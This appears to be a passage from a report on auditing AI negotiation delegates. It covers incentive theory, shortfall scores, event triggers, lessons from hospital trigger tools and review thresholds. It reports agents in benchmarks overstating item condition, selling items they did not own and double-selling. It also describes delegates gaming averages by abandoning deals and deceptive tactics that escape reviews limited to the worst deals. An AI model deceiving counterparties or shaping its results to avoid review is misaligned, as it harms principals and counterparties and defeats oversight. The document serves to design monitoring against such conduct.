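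Suppose a human buyer can put effort into getting a good price and take care to keep the client's information confidential. Effort raises the chance of a good price from 30% to 70%. Every good price triggers a confidentiality audit, with a $100 bonus for passing and a $100 fine for failing. A careful buyer passes 90% of the time and expects to gain $80 from an audit, while a careless one passes 40% of the time and expects to lose $20. Effort makes an audit 40 percentage points more likely, so it is worth an extra $32 to the careful buyer and costs the careless one $8. Auditing good prices therefore makes effort more worthwhile for a buyer who takes care, and care more worthwhile for one who puts in effort.

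If bad prices triggered the audits instead, the same effort would make an audit 40 percentage points less likely. The careful buyer would lose $32 by working harder on the price, and the careless one would gain $8. Auditing bad prices can therefore reward a buyer for getting good prices and neglecting confidentiality.

In *Incentives in Common Agency* (2001), Sinclair-Desgagné extended the scheme to cases with two principals, such as a company's shareholders, who care about profit, and a regulator, who cares about compliance. The regulator would inspect when profits are high, and managers would welcome the inspection because they are paid well if they have complied. Delaware and Pennsylvania were then trying a similar scheme for industrial safety, and Sinclair-Desgagné called the early results promising. The principals have to agree in advance on which task to monitor continuously. The agent's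 prudence must again exceed three times its risk aversion, or it costs too much to make the audit attractive.

### Results that look too good

Incentive models sometimes recommend auditing both very bad and very good outcomes. *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (Young, 1986) showed that this can happen when the agent's prudence is sometimes above and sometimes below three times their risk aversion. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné credit Lambert (1985) with the same result for cases where the outcome and the audit finding are correlated even at a given level of effort. This correlation probably exists in negotiations, because the counterparty's stubbornness affects both the price and the transcript.

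Very good results may come from gambling, which is the more intuitive reason to distrust them. In *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022), an agent knows whether it is good or bad at its job and wants the principal to keep it on. A good agent produces better results on average. Either type can choose how variable its results are, above some minimum, but can't change its average, and the principal sees only the result. A bad agent takes more risk, hoping for a result that looks like a good agent's. The principal therefore keeps agents whose results fall within a middle range and replaces those above or below it.

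This equilibrium requires the minimum variability to be small enough. If the principal thinks the current agent and a replacement are equally likely to be good, any minimum works. If it thinks the current agent has a 75% chance of being good and a replacement has a 50% chance, the minimum standard deviation must be less than about two thirds of the gap between the two types' averages. Otherwise, both types take as little risk as possible, and a single lower threshold is enough.

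A variation on the earlier example shows how the inference works. Sound agents' scores still have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and weak agents' scores still have a mean of 0, but their standard deviation is now 2. If the two types are equally common, a score points to a weak agent where

½ e^(−*x*²/8) > e^(−(*x* − 1)²/2)

Taking logarithms turns this into 3*x*² − 8*x* + 4 > 8 ln 2, which holds when *x* is below about −0.18 or above about 2.85. For weak agents, 46% of results fall below the lower cut-off and 8% above the upper one, compared with 12% and 3% for sound agents.

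If only 10% of deals come from weak agents, the probability that a given score came from one is as follows:

| Score | Weak agents' standard deviation is 1 | Weak agents' standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 58% | 75% |
| −1 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 40% |

A score of 4 is almost proof of soundness in one column and good reason for a review in the other, but such scores are rare. Suppose 200 of 2,000 deals come from weak agents whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the principal can review 100 deals. On average, it would find the most deals by weak agents, 64, by reviewing the 89 worst deals and the 11 best. Reviewing the 100 worst would find 61, so including the upper tail adds only about three if the sole aim is detection.

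Investigating suspiciously good deals may add even less once agents respond. A weak agent that knew the cut-offs of −0.18 and 2.85 would land between them 46% of the time with a standard deviation of 2, but 57% of the time with a standard deviation of 1, so it would take less risk. In Espinosa and Ray's model, with equally common types and a minimum standard deviation of 1, both sides stop adjusting when the weak agent's standard deviation is about 1.44 and the cut-offs are about 0.14 and 3.71. The threat of investigation has then usefully reduced the weak agent's risk-taking, but only about 0.5% of its results exceed the upper cut-off, so a reviewer would find few weak agents there.

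Evidence from fund management, one of the model's intended applications, is mixed. Espinosa and Ray report that the chief executive of Skandia Fund Management described gradually dropping managers whose returns were too far above or below an index. Across the industry, however, investors tend to move their money to funds with high returns. That may be reasonable, because luck in this market is large relative to differences in skill, and under those conditions the best policy in the model can also be to drop only managers whose returns fall below a threshold.

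Aggressive bargaining can also produce results at both extremes, as it did in the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues, so such results don't necessarily mean that an AI delegate is hiding a weakness. The principal in Espinosa and Ray's model sees a single result and can't observe the risk behind it, but a principal whose delegate makes hundreds of similar deals can measure how much its results vary. Reviewing exceptionally good deals is more useful for finding out how the delegate got them. If the delegate gets a low purchase price by lying to the seller, the principal could face a legal dispute, and a review triggered only by bad deals would miss the lie.

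### What a random draw adds

Some audits check whether the agent reported the truth rather than how hard it worked. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), one person privately observes his uncertain income and has agreed to share the risk with another, who can verify the income only at a cost.

Without verification, the payment has to be fixed. If it varied with the reported income, the first person would always report whichever income required the smallest payment. A fixed payment is hardest to make when income is low, so the best contract requires verification only when income is low. Townsend used this to explain why lenders examine a company's accounts when it defaults, and why insurers don't investigate losses too small to claim. Principals normally see the price of a deal but may have to rely on the delegate's word for other facts,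 such as whether a rival supplier declined to quote.

Under Townsend's basic contract, the principal verifies every low report, but he also showed that verifying them at random can be better for both sides. Suppose that a false report would gain the agent $100 and getting caught would cost it $400. If the principal verifies one low report in five, a liar gains nothing on average (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $400 = $0), and the principal avoids four fifths of the cost of verification. This saving depends on a large penalty. If the principal can only take back the $100, the agent gains on average by lying unless every low report is verified.

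In 1989 Mookherjee and Png analyzed taxes and insurance and found that the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people who are found to have told the truth. Honest people in such models welcome an audit. Bisin and colleagues point out that many people find this result counterintuitive, and in their own model even a manager who has done nothing wrong earns less after an inspection.

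Random audits are also harder to evade. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on illegal hake sales. Inspectors visited markets either often or seldom, on either a predictable or an unpredictable schedule. Where visits were both frequent and predictable, vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination. Under predictable visits, freezing, another way around the rules, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. Frequent visits on a predictable schedule gave vendors more chances to learn it. A fixed price threshold for triggering review could be just as easy to learn.

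In the example with 2,000 deals, this protection modestly reduces the number of weak agents' deals that are reviewed. If the principal selects only 80 deals by score and draws the other 20 at random, the 80 would include about 57 deals by weak agents and the 20 about 2, for a total of 59 instead of 64. But every deal would have some chance of being reviewed, whatever its price, and the principal could use the random reviews to estimate how many failures the triggers miss.

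### Whose behavior an audit can change

The likelihood-ratio argument applies unchanged to software, since it requires only that sound and poor conduct lead to different results. Prudence and risk aversion describe how someone values pay, so they give the principal no reason to favor investigating bad deals over suspiciously good ones, or the reverse, when the delegate earns no pay.

If the delegate is a model that doesn't learn from its deals, an audit can't deter it in the economic sense. Telling it that someone may review its conduct might change its behavior, but that would be a response to its instructions, and only an experiment could show how large the effect is. People can still use the review to change the model, its instructions or its authority. The choice of deals to review should therefore depend mainly on where reviews are likely to detect problems, with most going to the worst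 deals, a few to the best and the rest to a random sample.

Deterrence matters for the people and companies behind the delegate. An employee who writes its instructions has a salary and a career, so the incentive models apply almost as written. A vendor that sells the delegate as a service may earn a fee linked to savings and will want to keep the contract. It resembles Sinclair-Desgagné's agent because it can improve the price at the expense of duties that the fee doesn't measure, and Espinosa and Ray's because it could choose riskier tactics to make a weak product look strong. A vendor with many customers probably worries little about the risk on any single contract, in which case it matters less whether that risk falls on good or bad deals. One customer's audits are unlikely to affect the developer of the underlying model unless customers share their findings or the developer faces liability.

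If deterrence works, reviewers will also find few failures, and a principal that judges reviews by their positive predictive value will be tempted to cut the audit budget. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, found that a government that can't bind itself to keep auditing income tax can do as well as one that can if it hands audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme. A company could similarly put the review budget under someone who doesn't have to justify it by the number of failures found.

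Audit findings can also become training data, and training on them is then the closest equivalent of deterrence. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which covers tasks with many steps, treats the final outcome as one inspection and lets the designer spend resources on others at chosen earlier steps, such as checks that a milestone is correct. The learner receives the result of each inspection. A process review could supply these intermediate results for a negotiation.

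The choice of deals to review affects what the delegate learns. Suppose training rewards surplus share and deducts 0.5 for each failure that a review finds, and a deceptive tactic raises surplus share by 0.04 on average. If reviewers examine a random 10% of deals and always recognize the tactic, the average deduction is 0.05, which exceeds the gain, so training should discourage the tactic. If they examine only the worst deals, and the tactic keeps deals out of that group, there is no deduction and training reinforces the tactic. Reviewing the best deals would catch this tactic more often than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

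Sinclair-Desgagné's scheme may suit a training process better than it suits many employees, because a delegate trained to maximize average reward doesn't have to be compensated for risk, so the strict condition on prudence no longer applies. The scheme still requires a reward for passing a review. If reviews of good deals can only lower the score, even a careful delegate will sometimes lose points to a reviewer's mistake, and it may learn to settle for prices that don't attract attention.

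## Choosing what opens a review

To review the worst deals first, a principal has to identify them. Comparing prices directly doesn't work, because $588 could be a good price for one laptop and a terrible price for another. Some failures also don't affect the price. A principal therefore needs two kinds of trigger. A score trigger estimates how much worse a deal was than expected and flags it if the shortfall is large enough. An event trigger flags every deal in which something specific happened, such as a refund or a price beyond the principal's limit.

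### Scoring a single deal

The shortfall score measures the gap between the actual and the expected price in standard deviations. For a purchase, it is

shortfall score = (price paid − expected price) ÷ standard deviation of such gaps in past deals

For a sale, the gap is the expected price minus the price received, so a higher score always means a worse deal for the principal.

Suppose a delegate pays $588 for a refurbished laptop. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Similar laptops sold for about $500 last quarter, and prices have since risen by 4%, which makes $520. This seller usually gets 5% more than others for the same goods, so the expected price is $546, and the delegate paid $42 more. In past laptop purchases, the gap between actual and expected prices had a standard deviation of 5% of the expected price, or $27.30 here. The shortfall score is the $42 overpayment divided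 by $27.30, or about 1.5.

If the principal ignored who the seller was, the expected price would be $520 and the gap $68. Its past predictions would also have been less accurate. With a standard deviation of 6%, or $31.20, the score would be 2.2. A principal that flags scores above 2 would then review this purchase only because it had ignored the seller.

Experiments suggest that the calculation should account for the counterparty. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronics and houses. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, but when it was the seller, changing the buyer shifted the discount by only 2.6 points. Liang and Xu found similar variation when models bargained against others from the same provider.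 On average, the buyer's share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If the two sides' limits were $100 apart, prices would differ by $30 between OpenAI's models and Alibaba's. A principal seldom knows which model a supplier uses, but it can estimate an adjustment from the supplier's past deals.

The expected price should adjust only for circumstances the delegate couldn't choose. If the estimate accounts for the delegate's opening offer, for example, a delegate that opens far too high will get a price that looks normal. Whether to adjust for the seller depends on who chose it. A company that assigns a supplier to its delegate should adjust for that supplier. But if the delegate picked an expensive seller out of ten, the adjustment would hide a poor choice, and $520 would be the fairer expectation for the laptop.

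The principal has to calculate the standard deviation from deals of the same kind. Paying 6% too much is unusual for a new phone, which many shops sell at nearly the same price, but unremarkable for a used car. The principal should also leave the deal it is scoring out of the data, because a very bad price would raise the expected price and so seem less bad. Past failures also make a bad price seem less unusual, because they inflate the standard deviation. It is safer to measure the spread of the middle half of past gaps and divide it by 1.35, which gives the standard deviation if the gaps follow a normal distribution.

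Rare items need an extra allowance. When the expected price is the average of *n* comparable deals, the error in that average multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/*n*). That adds 12% with four comparable deals and 1% with fifty.

### What to compare the price with

A market-price benchmark has the advantage that the delegate can't influence it. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how a company could build one from a product catalog. They had 13 language models bargain with a simulated counterparty over artificial prices, then had most of them bargain over prices based on 831 Amazon products. They used each product's reference price and its historical high and low.

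The test also shows a weakness of market prices. Relative to the range of possible prices, the gap between the two sides' limits was only about a tenth as wide with the Amazon data as in the artificial version. If laptops sell for $400 to $700 but this buyer's and seller's limits are only $20 apart, a delegate can concede the entire $20 and barely change its shortfall score. Market prices are also inaccurate for items in unusual condition, and a list price is a poor guide if most buyers negotiate a discount.

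The principal's own past deals match its goods and terms more closely, but they also reflect the delegate's habits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each model kept much the same bargaining style against six kinds of counterparty, from candid to aggressive. Comparing a new deal with past ones should therefore work well for detecting a sudden change, such as one after a software update, but poorly for detecting that the delegate has always conceded too early.

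Comparing an agent's results with those of other agents on the same task can show whether it negotiates worse than they do. Project Deal allowed this comparison by selling the same items in several parallel markets. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,800 scenarios, with identical hidden limits and random draws. Among the models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the average surplus share ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. A principal can't rerun a negotiation with a real supplier, so it would have to run the comparison in a simulation and repeat it when models change. The comparison also can't detect a weakness that all the agents share.

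Bargaining theory can provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on any agent's habits. Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium for their supply-chain task, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, agreement would take 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. They could calculate this because they had set both sides' profits, the possible levels of demand and the cost of delay, which a real buyer would mostly have to guess. Perfect play is also a harsh standard for judging conduct. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy against their simulated counterparty, and the top model got only 77% of the surplus that strategy would have earned.

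A simpler theoretical benchmark assumes the two sides split the surplus equally. Where one side's limit is unknown, Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the midpoint of its plausible range. If a buyer would pay up to $600 and thinks the seller's minimum is between $400 and $500, the expected price is halfway between $600 and $450, or $525. The result depends on the estimated range, and if the seller's minimum could be anywhere from $450 to $550, the expected price rises to $550. AI agents also don't reliably split the surplus equally, as the differences between providers show.

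The principal's limit is the easiest figure to obtain but probably the worst basis for a score. Zhu and colleagues gave their buying agents budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Agents with high budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Suppose one buyer with a limit of $1,200 pays the full retail price of $1,000, and another with a limit of $900 pays $880 for the same product. The first paid $200 less than its limit and the second paid $20 less, so a trigger based on the limit would flag the second purchase, even though its price was lower.

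Most principals can sensibly start with a market price adjusted for the counterparty and run occasional simulations to check whether other agents would generally do better. The limit is more useful as an event trigger.

### Deals that one price can't describe

A principal who asks for a comfortable office chair that isn't too expensive hasn't set a price limit, and the cheapest chair may be the worst outcome. The delegate can ask for a price range and a ranking of a few sample chairs. It should record the answers before it starts bargaining. Otherwise, it could adjust the stated preferences to fit the deal it got. If the answers are still ambiguous, a program can score the deal under several plausible interpretations. The deal should be reviewed if it scores poorly under all of them, and the principal should be consulted if it scores poorly under only some. Scores based on guesses about taste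 will be noisy, as the agents' book rankings in Project Swap were.

Many business deals cover several terms. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents negotiate contracts that combine a price with other numerical terms and choices between options, and a formula scores each contract against the buyer's preferences. A principal can do the same by putting a dollar value on each term. If getting the laptop five days sooner is worth $10 a day, the $588 purchase is equivalent to one at $538, which is below the expected price. A score based on price alone would penalize the delegate for a good trade.

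The number of possible agreements rises quickly with the number of terms. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) includes a job negotiation with about 10,000 of them. It also uses a simpler game called CaSiNo, in which two players divide three units each of food, water and firewood. Each unit is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a player, depending on the player's priorities. Suppose the delegate most wants food and least wants firewood, and the other player's priorities are the reverse:

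| Delegate receives | Delegate's points | Other player's points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 food, 1 water, 2 firewood | 20 | 16 |
| 3 food, 2 water | 23 | 19 |

Both players could have had three more points than they got in the deal that gave the delegate 20. Someone who saw only that deal might still accept it as a fair compromise, since the delegate got more than half of the 36 points available to it. Detecting this kind of failure requires some idea of what the other side wanted, so a score based only on the principal's preferences often won't reveal it.

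A failed negotiation has no price. If the principal drops failures from the data, a delegate can improve its average by closing only excellent deals and abandoning the rest, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out. In its tests, the agents that captured the most surplus per deal were the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest profit rate of any seller but completed relatively few sales. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore calculates an agent's average gain both for completed deals and for all negotiations.

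The two averages are linked if a failure counts as zero. Where a deal was possible,

average surplus share = share of negotiations closed × average surplus share in closed deals

In Zhang and colleagues' results, counting unclosed deals as zero changes which model ranks first. GLM-5.1 had the highest surplus share in closed deals, at 0.721, compared with 0.699 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% of the possible deals and Claude closed 99.3%, so Claude had the higher overall share, at 0.694 compared with 0.686.

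Counting every failure as zero would be unfair when no deal was possible. A third of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios had no price both sides could accept, and all but one of the 13 models correctly made no deal in any of them. Real principals don't know which negotiations could have produced a deal, but they can check the counterparty's last offer. If that offer was within the principal's limit, the delegate turned down a deal the principal would have accepted, which justifies a review unless a better deal followed.

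The principal also needs a sensible unit for counting failures. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) deals with a seller that negotiates separately with several buyers at once. If the seller has one item, all but one of these conversations should fail, so the principal should ask whether the item sold and for how much. A high surplus share isn't enough, because selling the folding bike for $38 to someone with a limit of $40 captures most of the range but is a poor result if a buyer in another conversation was willing to pay $80.

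### Events that open a review

Event triggers need no estimate of the expected price. Some depend only on the result, while others already look at what the delegate did:

| Event | What it examines | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price beyond the principal's limit | Outcome | The principal approved an exception |
| Purchase above the retail price | Outcome | The item was scarce |
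| Price exactly at the limit | Outcome | The other side had nothing more to give |
| No deal, although the last offer was within the limit | Outcome and last offer | A better offer was available |
| Reversal, refund or cancellation | Later outcome | The buyer's plans changed |
| Complaint | Outcome as someone experienced it | The person expected too much |
| Acceptance of the first offer | Conduct | The first offer was good |
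| Required approval missing from the log | Conduct | The principal agreed by phone |
| Same item promised to two buyers | Conduct across deals | The first buyer had withdrawn |

Checking conduct on every deal takes little work, because a program can make the checks in the table from a few recorded facts without reading the conversation. These checks are in effect a very small process review that doesn't wait for a bad outcome, and they can catch failures that don't affect the price.

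*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. Its platform lists a sale as completed once both sides have confirmed it, whether or not the buyer got what the seller promised. The simulation also keeps its own record of each item's owner and condition, and of the sales already agreed. Under ordinary instructions, 15% of the tested sellers' agreed sales were listed as completed even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the figure rose to 33%, and average weekly earnings per agent from $20 to $33. Most of the increase came from items the sellers had never owned. Many of these sales would have counted as successes under a score trigger.

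All five models that Wang and colleagues tested also tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even without such instructions. A reviewer who read either conversation alone might find nothing wrong, but comparing the agreed sales with the inventory reveals the conflict. Fixed rules of this kind were enough to detect double-selling, missing items and overstated conditions, but the researchers needed a language model to judge other failures, such as false claims about a seller's reputation. A principal should start with events that fixed rules can detect, using records from the platform or the payment system rather than the delegate's own account.

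Some events are too common to be useful triggers on their own. If a delegate accepts first offers as readily as some agents did in Microsoft's earlier marketplace simulation, flagging every such deal would be little better than reviewing deals at random. Combining this trigger with a shortfall score would help, because accepting a first offer matters mainly when the offer was poor.

The length of a negotiation may be a misleading trigger for review. Zhu and colleagues list endless haggling without agreement as one of the main risks of AI negotiation, along with settling too early. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, the flagship models took more rounds to agree than the weakest ones (3.25 compared with 2.75) and achieved more of the possible joint gain before the cost of delay (98.9% compared with 91.0%). Flagging every long negotiation in that experiment would have directed attention to the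 better agents.

A price exactly at the limit is more suspicious, because a counterparty that has learned the limit would offer that price. The check only works if the limit is an unusual number. Many principals set limits such as $500 and many sellers charge $500, so the two can match by chance.

### Trigger lists in hospitals

Nobody seems to have measured how well such a list works for AI delegates in real use, but hospitals have tested trigger lists for decades as a way to find adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, used a list of 18 screening criteria. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, introduced the Global Trigger Tool. It now has 53 triggers, including a sharp drop in hemoglobin, which may indicate bleeding, and a dose of naloxone,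 an antidote to opioids.

Both methods have two stages. A nurse first searches the patient's record for the listed signs, without having to establish what happened. Under the Global Trigger Tool, this search is usually limited to 20 minutes. A physician examines the record only if the nurse finds any of these signs, and decides whether care harmed the patient.

*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviews 100 studies from 37 countries. The averages below include specificity, the share of unharmed patients whose records the triggers do not flag.

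| | Global Trigger Tool | Harvard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 87% | 84% |
| **Specificity** | 68% | 12% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 55% | 44% |

Only 34 of the review's 100 studies reported any predictive values, so these averages rest on fewer studies than its size suggests. The figures for the Global Trigger Tool come from about ten studies, and the specificity of the Harvard criteria comes from one. That study's figures are consistent only if about 42% of the records contained an adverse event, but the review gives the study's adverse event rate as 11.9%. The figures probably describe a preselected group of records. Within that group, the criteria had a positive predictive value of 38%, slightly below the 42% expected from picking records at random.

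The Harvard criteria did better in Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*. Because serious and preventable harm is more common among patients who die, the study examined deaths in a Dutch hospital. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity 58%, so the triggers would still flag 42% of deaths in which care had done no harm. The sensitivity estimate is less certain than it looks because it comes from a sample of 100 records, in which a committee found two adverse events among the 30 records without triggers in either of two screenings.

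A principal shouldn't expect the same positive predictive values, because they depend on the base rate. If a delegate commits process failures in 10% of its deals, triggers with the Global Trigger Tool's average sensitivity and specificity would flag 37% of deals, and only 23% of those would contain a failure. Reviewers would find failures 2.3 times as often as in a random sample, but they would still have a lot of records to read.

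### Common triggers and informative ones

Averages for a whole list conceal large differences between triggers. Wolf, Verri and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, examined 174 patients at a hospital in Ulm, Germany, with a version of the Global Trigger Tool adapted for older people. The three most frequent triggers appeared about equally often:

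| Trigger | Times found | Linked to an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin drop of more than 25% | 62 | 95% |
| Transfusion or use of blood products | 58 | 81% |
| Admission to intensive care | 50 | 42% |

The 95% predictive value of a large drop in hemoglobin is less impressive than it seems, because the drop is nearly the same thing as anemia. Wolf and colleagues counted anemia after an operation as an adverse event, and it was the most common one they found. In a negotiation, a price beyond the limit would have a similarly high predictive value, because it is almost the failure itself. Admission to intensive care is more like a high shortfall score, since either can follow from a mistake or a difficult case.

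In children, two of the same triggers were rarely linked to adverse events. Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, tested 88 triggers on 600 records from a Swedish children's hospital. Nurses found triggers 3,598 times, and 22.9% of these were linked to an adverse event, compared with 4.5% for transfusions and 2.7% for hemoglobin drops.

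Part of the difference comes from how triggers were counted. If a child had five transfusions after one hemorrhage, the nurses recorded five triggers, but the physicians linked only one to the adverse event. When each record is counted once, 48.9% of the records with triggers contained harm, more than double the overall figure for triggers. But counting can't explain all of the contrast with Ulm. Hemoglobin drops occurred in 46 children and led to an adverse event in at most three of them (7%). A principal should likewise count each flagged deal once, however many alerts it sets off, and should not assume that a trigger that works for buying office supplies will work for selling used cars.

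Even similar triggers perform differently from one hospital to another. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies in which software did some or all of the searching. The positive predictive value of naloxone as a trigger ranged from 20% to 91%, and that of low blood sugar from 16% to 60%, partly because hospitals define their triggers differently. For a common test of blood clotting, some used a cut-off of 4 and others 6. Several studies suggested adjusting cut-offs to the patient's characteristics, much as a shortfall score adjusts for the type of deal.

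Unbeck and colleagues' results also include rough equivalents of a complaint and a reversed deal. Documented dissatisfaction with care pointed to an adverse event 54% of the time, a repeat operation did so 50% of the time, and an unplanned return within 30 days did so 23% of the time. But dissatisfaction appeared only 13 times in 600 records. So a complaint can be a good reason to open a review, even though waiting for complaints is a poor way to find most problems.

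### Pruning the list

It is reasonable to start with a long list of triggers and shorten it after a trial, as Unbeck and colleagues did. They cut their 88 triggers to 29, removing the hemoglobin and transfusion triggers and merging others. They kept pain, which had a positive predictive value of only 26%, because it mattered for the quality of care, and they tightened its definition. They gave little weight to how often a trigger appeared. For the most frequent one, a failure of the heart, breathing or nervous system, reviewers found an adverse event only 4% of the time it appeared.

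Narrowing the definition of a poor trigger can fix it. Klein and colleagues' hospital used to flag patients who had been admitted for a related reason in the previous 12 months. Most of those flagged were on planned repeat visits, such as for chemotherapy, so the hospital shortened the period to three months. A refund trigger might also need narrowing if customers routinely return things that don't fit.

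Pérez Zapata, Rodríguez Cuéllar and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events*, used statistics to do the pruning. Reviewers in 31 Spanish hospitals read the records of 1,132 surgical patients, including those without triggers, so the researchers could measure sensitivity as well as positive predictive value. A regression then selected the triggers that added information to the others:

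| | 40 triggers | 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| **Specificity** | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 66.5% | 70.1% |

With the shorter list, reviewers would open about 425 records instead of 463 and miss about 10 more of the 357 harmed patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the extra missed cases are. The real benefit is likely to be a little smaller, because the researchers tested the 12 triggers on the same records they used to choose them. The Swedish list of 29 triggers was not tested on new records either.

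Pruning a trigger list by positive predictive value can't reveal which triggers are missing. In Ulm, 17% of the adverse events had no trigger, and reviewers found them only by reading the full records, which took 60 to 90 minutes each. Wolf and colleagues had already added triggers for problems common in old age, and one of these, new confusion, helped identify 28 cases of delirium. A principal could likewise add triggers based on its own experience. For example, a company that sells one-off items should check for double-selling, but this check would be pointless for a company with many identical items in stock.

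For each trigger, the principal should record how many deals it flagged, how many of those contained a process failure, and how many failures no other trigger would have caught. The last number matters because refunds, complaints and bad prices often come from the same deals. The principal can drop a trigger that duplicates another, even if its predictive value is high, but should keep one that rarely fires if it catches a serious breach, such as the delegate selling something the principal doesn't own.

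### Harm and fault

Hospital trigger lists mostly find harm, which can occur without a mistake. For example, a patient can have an allergic reaction to a drug that nobody could have predicted. Reviewers in Pérez Zapata and colleagues' study judged only 34% of the adverse events preventable. The study's reported sensitivity and specificity for preventable harm imply that about three in ten flagged records contained preventable harm, compared with two thirds for harm of any kind. In Unbeck and colleagues' study, the preventable share was 79%, partly because reviewers were instructed to treat certain kinds of harm as preventable.

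Outcome-triggered review of a delegate is harder than the hospital version. The physician in a hospital's second stage decides whether the patient was harmed. A high shortfall score already shows that the principal probably lost money, so the reviewer of a negotiation has to decide whether the delegate was at fault. The hospital figures for preventable harm are therefore a better guide to what a price trigger might achieve than the headline figures. Even they may be too optimistic, since harm can be preventable without anyone having fallen below the standard of care.

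Standard trigger tools also leave out errors that hurt nobody. Unbeck and colleagues designed their final list so that hospitals could record these incidents too. The equivalent for a delegate would be revealing the principal's limit to a seller that did not use it. The delegate's trigger list therefore needs some triggers for conduct, even if they seldom coincide with a loss. The principal should record loss and fault separately for every review. If refunds usually involve a loss but no fault by the delegate, the remedy may be a different supplier or better product data.

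## Setting the threshold for one deal and for a run of deals

A shortfall score ranks deals from best to worst, but it doesn't show where reviewing should stop. A lower threshold catches more process failures but also triggers more reviews that find nothing. To set it, the principal must compare the cost of a review with the value of catching a failure.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *C* be the cost of a review, *V* the value of catching a process failure, and *p* the probability that a deal with a given score contains one. A review gains *pV* on average, so it is worthwhile when

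*pV* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*

If a review costs $20 and catching a failure is worth $200, the principal should review every deal with more than a 10% chance of failure. At exactly 10%, ten reviews cost $200 and catch one failure on average, so they break even although the other nine find nothing.

The rule calls for investigating deals that are probably sound, which can feel wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, even if it doesn't suit the more likely case. A bank can sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost far more than refusing a legitimate one. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed a similar rule for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as saying that a doctor should treat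 once the probability of disease passes the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

The value of catching a failure is the hardest number to estimate. Most of it comes from improving later deals, and it can be large with an AI delegate because the same model and instructions handle every deal, so one correction may improve them all. The first review to uncover a faulty instruction might be worth thousands of dollars, but the twentieth to uncover the same fault is worth almost nothing. A constant $200 is at best an average over many separate faults.

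To turn the rule into a threshold, the principal can use the likelihood ratio *L* from the earlier formula, which is how many times more likely a score is under sound conduct than under a failure. With a base rate of *b*, the condition *p* > *C*/*V* becomes

1/*L* > [(1 − *b*)/*b*] ÷ (*V*/*C* − 1)

At a base rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. A deal is worth reviewing if its score is at least 2.1 times as likely after a process failure as after sound conduct.

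### An example with 10,000 deals

Suppose a delegate makes 10,000 deals, of which 500 contain a process failure. (The numbers are again invented.) Shortfall scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for sound deals and 1.5 for failures. If *d* is the gap between the two means, then

1/*L* = e^(*dx* − *d*²/2)

Setting this equal to 2.1 gives the best threshold:

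*x* = *d*/2 + ln(2.1)/*d* = 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25

| Threshold | Deals flagged | Failures caught | Missed failures | Positive predictive value | Gain after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 154 | 346 | 42% | $23,400 |
| 1.5 | 885 | 250 | 250 | 28% | $32,300 |
| 1.25 | 1,307 | 300 | 200 | 23% | $33,800 |
| 1 | 1,853 | 346 | 154 | 19% | $32,100 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 5% | −$100,000 |

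The threshold of 2 has the highest positive predictive value in the table, but it leaves the principal about $10,000 worse off than a threshold of 1.25. Even the best threshold misses 200 failures, because finding them would cost more than it is worth.

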